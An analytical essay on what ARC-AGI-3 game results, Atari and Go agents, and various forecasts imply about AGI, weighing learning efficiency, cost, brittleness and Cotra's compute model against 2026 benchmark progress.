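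A stricter critic could accept the language models' results and still ask how well systems with few priors learn. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that starts from random values and trains for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, without a language model or synthetic data. It solves 44% of the public test puzzles in the first ARC set and 7% in the second. Vakde argues that the benchmark is still unsolved for anyone who cares about learning from little data, and on these numbers he's right. Atari 100k similarly tests how well game-playing agents learn from limited experience. But human testers bring prior knowledge to the puzzles, so a system that starts with none isn't the obvious one to compare with them.

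### Dollars and energy

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public set, a finished game costs about $35 in fees. Astra therefore cost roughly ten times as much per game, though people might finish fewer of the harder hidden games, which would narrow the gap.

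The comparison is much worse for Astra if we count energy. ARC Prize estimates that a tester's brain uses electricity worth about 0.067 cents per game. OpenAI's price also has to cover chips, staff and profit, but if only 1% of it went on electricity, that would still be $3.42 a game, or about 5,000 times as much as for the brain.

On Chollet's original definition, this isn't an objection to Astra's intelligence. Anyone who counts resources, as Pei Wang does, has a real argument that people are still more efficient. That argument may not hold for long, because the contest entries are so much cheaper to run. If a processor like the one in Frieder's system rents for $2 an hour, the system's nine-hour run costs $18, about a thousandth of Astra's bill. Its score was about three-quarters of Astra's, though on a different set of games.

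Low cost alone is a poor measure of intelligence, though. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a puzzle-solver with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 test at $0.000035 a puzzle. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% on hidden puzzles at 20 cents each. Ranking the two by score per dollar would put the weaker solver about 3,000 times ahead.

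### Games with a fixed ending

The foundation's own reservation is that the games are tidy. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, each level has a definite goal, and the player can tell when a level is over because the next one begins. Much of what people have to learn isn't like this. Someone who starts a company or a research project may not know for years whether the goal was sensible.

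This is a good reason not to treat 100% as proof of AGI, and the foundation had said so at the launch, before any model did well. But it wasn't quite even-handed. When ARC Prize published its human data, it wrote "We do not yet have AGI" and called the dataset "the receipt". If the gap between people and machines on these games was evidence that AGI hadn't arrived, the gap's disappearance must be some evidence that it has, though not conclusive evidence.

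Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just discovering someone else's rules. The right human baseline for such a test is unclear, because most members of the public could make some progress in an ARC-AGI-3 game within 20 minutes, but very few would invent anything in that time.

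## What the two readings predict about general capability

People have drawn opposite conclusions about AGI from the same game results, partly because they mean different things by AGI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On the generality scale of Morris and colleagues, a system qualifies if it performs a wide range of tasks well, however much training that took. A system that learns slowly could therefore, with enough training, count as AGI on the skill reading years before it does on the efficiency reading, so two forecasts may be a decade apart only because they define AGI differently.

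### The argument from brittleness

The argument against reading much into game wins has two premises:

1. Programs that play a game at superhuman level often fail when someone changes the game slightly.
2. A general system would have to work in a world that keeps changing in ways its builders didn't foresee.

If both are true, game wins are weak evidence that anyone is close to building a general system.

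Chollet argued in November 2019 that AI systems were brittle and data-hungry, and couldn't take on new tasks without a lot of help from researchers. Many agents later proved brittle when tested on altered Atari games.

*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) reaches the same conclusion from the properties of Go. AlphaGo Zero, the program that came between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, learned Go without any human games. Go has almost every feature that makes a task easy to learn. Nothing is random or hidden, and a computer can simulate and score games with little computation. Only the number of possible moves makes it hard, so a program that masters Go has overcome just one of the difficulties that a general system would face.

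Gary Marcus, who had objected to calling AlphaZero a blank slate, applied the argument to GPT-6 Astra, a much more general system. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published on September 3, 2026, the same day as ARC Prize's results for the model, he called the model impressive but said its success was not proof of AGI. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had urged for nearly a decade, and said the key question was how robust that ability is. He expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

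This argument is weaker than the one about Atari, because researchers had watched the Atari agents fail on altered games. Astra had just succeeded on games it had never seen, and Marcus was predicting that it would fail elsewhere. He has at least made some of his doubts testable. At the end of 2024 he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks for AI, and Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no system had managed any of them. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3 is fairly close to that task, although its games are much smaller than commercial ones.

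### AlphaGo Zero as a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence in an old dispute with the economist Robin Hanson. They had argued about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected accumulated human knowledge, spread across many specialized companies, to keep any one system from pulling far ahead.

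Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become superhuman after three days of self-play, with a simpler design than its predecessor's. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never threatening a professional to playing far better than any human. He argued that if a simple method can do this without general intelligence, we shouldn't count on human knowledge to slow AI down in other fields.

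Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI. His argument is about how fast a method can improve, so it doesn't depend on whether the trained program could cope with a different board. Someone who accepts the efficiency reading and thinks AlphaGo Zero wasn't very intelligent can still find his argument alarming.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists or fit lines to data. Programmers have had superhuman tools of this kind for decades, but most useful software combines many of them in complicated ways. In an earlier post about computer Go on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he had written that big innovations are rare and most value comes from many small ones. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed mainly about how many more such tools a general system would need. One more tool can't settle that, though one that worked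 across many fields would support Yudkowsky's view. Hanson told AI Impacts, a forecasting group, that big individual innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*).

Language models have since provided better evidence than Go could. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, commented on Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple standard network with a lot of computing had beaten many specialized programs. Networks of that kind now write software, play chess and prove theorems. This supports Yudkowsky's view of how far a few general methods can go, and Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates looks far too slow. But Hanson has been right so far that no single company would leave the others behind. Patel (2025) observes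 in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the three leading companies keep overtaking one another every month or so.

### When inefficient learning is good enough

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a reason to worry less about how systems get their skill. He starts from the premise that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. He argues that built-in human knowledge helps at first but later holds a system back, while search and learning keep improving as computing grows. He concludes that general methods that use a lot of computing work best in the long run, and cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

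Sutton and Chollet agree more than this suggests. Sutton wants "AI agents that can discover like we can", not agents that contain what people have already discovered, and Chollet gives no credit for answers that engineers put in. They disagree about whether it matters how much practice an agent needs to discover something.

A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, objected that these systems still rely on human ingenuity, only in different places. People design image networks to recognize an object anywhere in the picture, and people label the training images. He also objected to how much power and money the systems need. A self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a brain, and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. Brooks was right about the hidden human work. In 2025, companies were still paying experts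 a great deal to write examples for language models. But he also thought such expensive training couldn't be sustained, and so far the companies have sustained it.

Sutton's argument depends on turning computation into experience. That is easy in Go, where a program can play millions of games against itself, but much harder when the experience comes from patients or customers. The Atari 100k agents offer a partial solution, since they made up for limited play by doing more computation with each frame.

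In a comment on an essay by Patel (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI systems will probably overcome inefficient learning with a set of tricks, including one that relies on copying, which he called "learn once deploy many". Suppose a person needs 2,000 hours, about a working year, to become good at a job, and an AI needs a thousand times as much. A million copies of the AI could collect those two million hours of practice in two hours each. If the company can combine what they learn, every copy will then have the skill.

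Gathering experience through many copies of an AI works only for skills that many employers want. If the AI has to learn the habits of one small firm, a million copies don't help, because the firm produces too little experience for them to learn from. At 2,000 hours a year, the AI would need a thousand years there to get 2 million hours of experience. Efficient learning therefore matters most for knowledge that is local, rare or quickly out of date, and much less for skills such as programming in a popular language.

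Greenblatt also explained why more efficient learning would matter so much. He estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as many. If a machine could learn as well as the best people from the same experience and computation, companies would already have enough hardware for a vastly superhuman system. On this view, inefficient learning is one thing holding AI back, and people who think today's systems learn badly have some reason to expect a large jump in capability if anyone fixes the problem.

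### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks companies can't get around the problem for most work. In June 2025 he wrote that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. A language model might be better than a new employee on the first day, but it wouldn't have improved after six months. He compared writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving notes for the next. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person.

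In December Patel used this point to pose a dilemma for people who expected AGI soon. Companies were training their models to use web browsers, spreadsheets and other common software. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close. His example was a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a particular kind of cell. Engineers could train a network to do this, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and most jobs contain hundreds of tasks like that. He expected AGI within "the next decade or two".

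The dilemma is less strict than it looks, because even a very fast learner would save time by learning common software once before deployment, as Patel concedes. The companies' behaviour therefore shows only that advance training was cheaper in 2025. Patel's example of the slides is more convincing because it concerns local knowledge that copying can't supply.

Others shared his diagnosis. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Sutton were more hopeful in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that imitating human data was reaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and coding. Agents should instead, they argued, learn from the results of their own actions over months or years. One example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that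 started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error. Another was a health assistant that would track someone's sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice.

AlphaProof could get as much practice as its owners would pay for, because a computer can check a proof almost immediately. The health assistant would need a month to collect a month of someone's sleep data, so it would have to learn a lot from each month. Silver and Sutton's programme would therefore run into Patel's bottleneck wherever experience is slow to collect.

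Patel's critics mostly doubted that the inability to learn on the job was the main obstacle. Commenting on Patel's essay, Greenblatt wrote that AI systems in 2025 were usually limited by being poor agents or confused, and could not yet match what a software engineer does in three hours. One *AI 2027* author gave even odds that models would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. Patel found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AI that had it.

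The game results of 2026 count partly against Patel. The leading models learned unfamiliar games in ten or fewer playthroughs, mostly by keeping notes, a method he had compared to a hopeless way of teaching the saxophone. But he had also complained that summaries leave out the reasons for earlier decisions, and Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept only its own notes than when it kept its reasoning. Notes evidently work well for rules a player can write down. The games don't test skills that are hard to put into words, or whether a model improves over six months.

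### Learning efficiency in Cotra's forecast

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra gave learning efficiency a definite place in a forecast. Cotra worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the main version of the model, the computing needed for training is roughly

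$$C = F \times H \times N$$

*F* is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, which Cotra based on estimates for the human brain. *N* is the number of training samples. *H*, the effective horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes on average to get one useful piece of feedback. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that runs a sales campaign might get none for months. If feedback comes only at the end of a task, a task ten times as long needs ten times as much experience and computing.

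Larger networks also need more samples. Cotra assumed that *N* grows roughly with the 0.8 power of the network's size, so a network ten times as large needs about 6.3 times as many samples. Each second of experience also takes about ten times as much computing, so the total computing needed is about 63 times as large.

As an example, suppose *F* is 10¹⁶ operations per second and the largest training run in 2026 uses 10²⁷ operations. Patel says training compute has been growing more than fourfold a year, but he thinks this can't continue past this decade. We therefore assume fourfold annual growth until 2030 and a doubling every two years after that. We also assume feedback every ten seconds for the first row of the table and a wait of 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, for the other two.

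| Horizon | Samples | Total experience | Operations | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10¹³ | 3 million years | 10³⁰ | 2034 |
| 10,000 seconds | 10¹³ | 3 billion years | 10³³ | 2054 |
| 10,000 seconds | 10¹¹ | 30 million years | 10³¹ | 2041 |

The first date assumes four years of fourfold annual growth, which multiply 10²⁷ by 256 to give 2.56 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030. Reaching 10³⁰ takes another factor of 3.9, or about two doublings, which take four years. The longer horizon requires almost ten more doublings, which add 20 years. In the last row, the system learns as much from a hundredth of the samples, which removes 13 of those years.

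These dates illustrate the method and aren't forecasts. They leave out improvements in algorithms, and Cotra used wide ranges for each quantity, with horizons from one second to about 30 years. Still, the example shows why two people can agree about computer chips and disagree by decades about AGI, since a hundredfold improvement in learning efficiency moves the date as much as chips that are a hundred times cheaper.

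Cotra also had to decide whether transformative AI would need to be an efficient learner in Chollet's sense. Training directly for that ability could mean letting a model learn a whole new task before scoring it, which makes the horizon long. In 2020 Cotra took this possibility seriously and arrived at a median date of about 2050. A 2022 update moved the median to about 2040. One of several reasons was that Cotra now thought training on short tasks might be enough. In effect, the update shifted weight from learning efficiency to skill.

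The largest uncertainty in the model is how well training on short tasks transfers to long ones. If an AI system learns to plan from tasks that take minutes and can then work for days, it doesn't need to be trained on long tasks. We can't determine from the formula whether that will happen.

### How the forecasts have done

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, produces a widely used measure of how well models handle long tasks. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%, called the model's time horizon. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the 50% time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days but was doubling every 135 days in 2025. At those rates, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold and 6.5-fold in a year, respectively.

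Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts from the previous 18 months. Most forecasters on one panel expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

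This record is evidence against inferring slow progress from the weaknesses of AI in 2024 or 2025. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed. Todd notes that Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy". But computers can check answers in mathematics, and Marcus expects AI to do best in fields where they can. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI wouldn't have had large effects on employment or GDP by then.

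Chollet has revised his view. In 2024 he told Patel that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, connects this remark with his criticism of the industry's focus on language models. For a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". After Astra's results in September 2026, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than he had previously forecast, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

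He could defend the statement about pretraining, since developers also train the newer models by reinforcement learning and let them reason at length. The claim that OpenAI had delayed AGI is harder to defend, because an OpenAI language model led him to bring his forecast forward. He deserves credit for designing a test that could prove him wrong and changing his mind when it did.

Paid work is a broader measure than games or mathematics. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The score rose 16-fold in 13 months, though the agents still fall short on most projects.

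The same announcement gives GPT-6 Astra about 21%, which means it failed to match a professional on about four out of five freelance projects. Yet Astra had won nearly all the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median person. Learning a small game quickly is therefore far from enough for ordinary paid work. Information Age (2026) quotes a researcher named Walsh making a similar point, that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI". Patel wants to know whether an agent would get better at working for the same client. The freelance index can't show this, because each project comes with a brief and ends on delivery.

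### What follows from brittleness

People who cite brittle game agents may mean that a particular agent won't transfer to other tasks, that its training method won't produce general abilities, or that the whole field is far from AGI.

Brittleness directly supports the claim about the particular agent. If a trained network misses the ball in Pong because the opponent stands still, we shouldn't expect it to drive a car.

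To judge the training method, researchers have to use it to train a system on something new. AlphaZero's method coped with nine chess variants, while KataGo kept losing to new ring-shaped groups of stones even after training on others. But KataGo's failure is evidence only against that form of self-play. Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, which start with much more knowledge, and those models have learned games that nobody prepared them for.

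The claim that the field is far from AGI also depends on the assumption that researchers won't soon find something better than the brittle method. In 2019 that was a guess about future research, and experiments on Breakout could hardly support it. People who expected AGI soon because AlphaGo won had to make a similar assumption, that whatever worked in Go would work elsewhere.

The failures of the most general systems, such as the freelance projects that Fable 5.2 can't yet do, are better evidence of how far the field is from AGI than any Atari agent's trouble with a changed paddle. But this evidence goes out of date quickly, since in October 2025 the best agent at the time was failing on 97.5% of the freelance projects.
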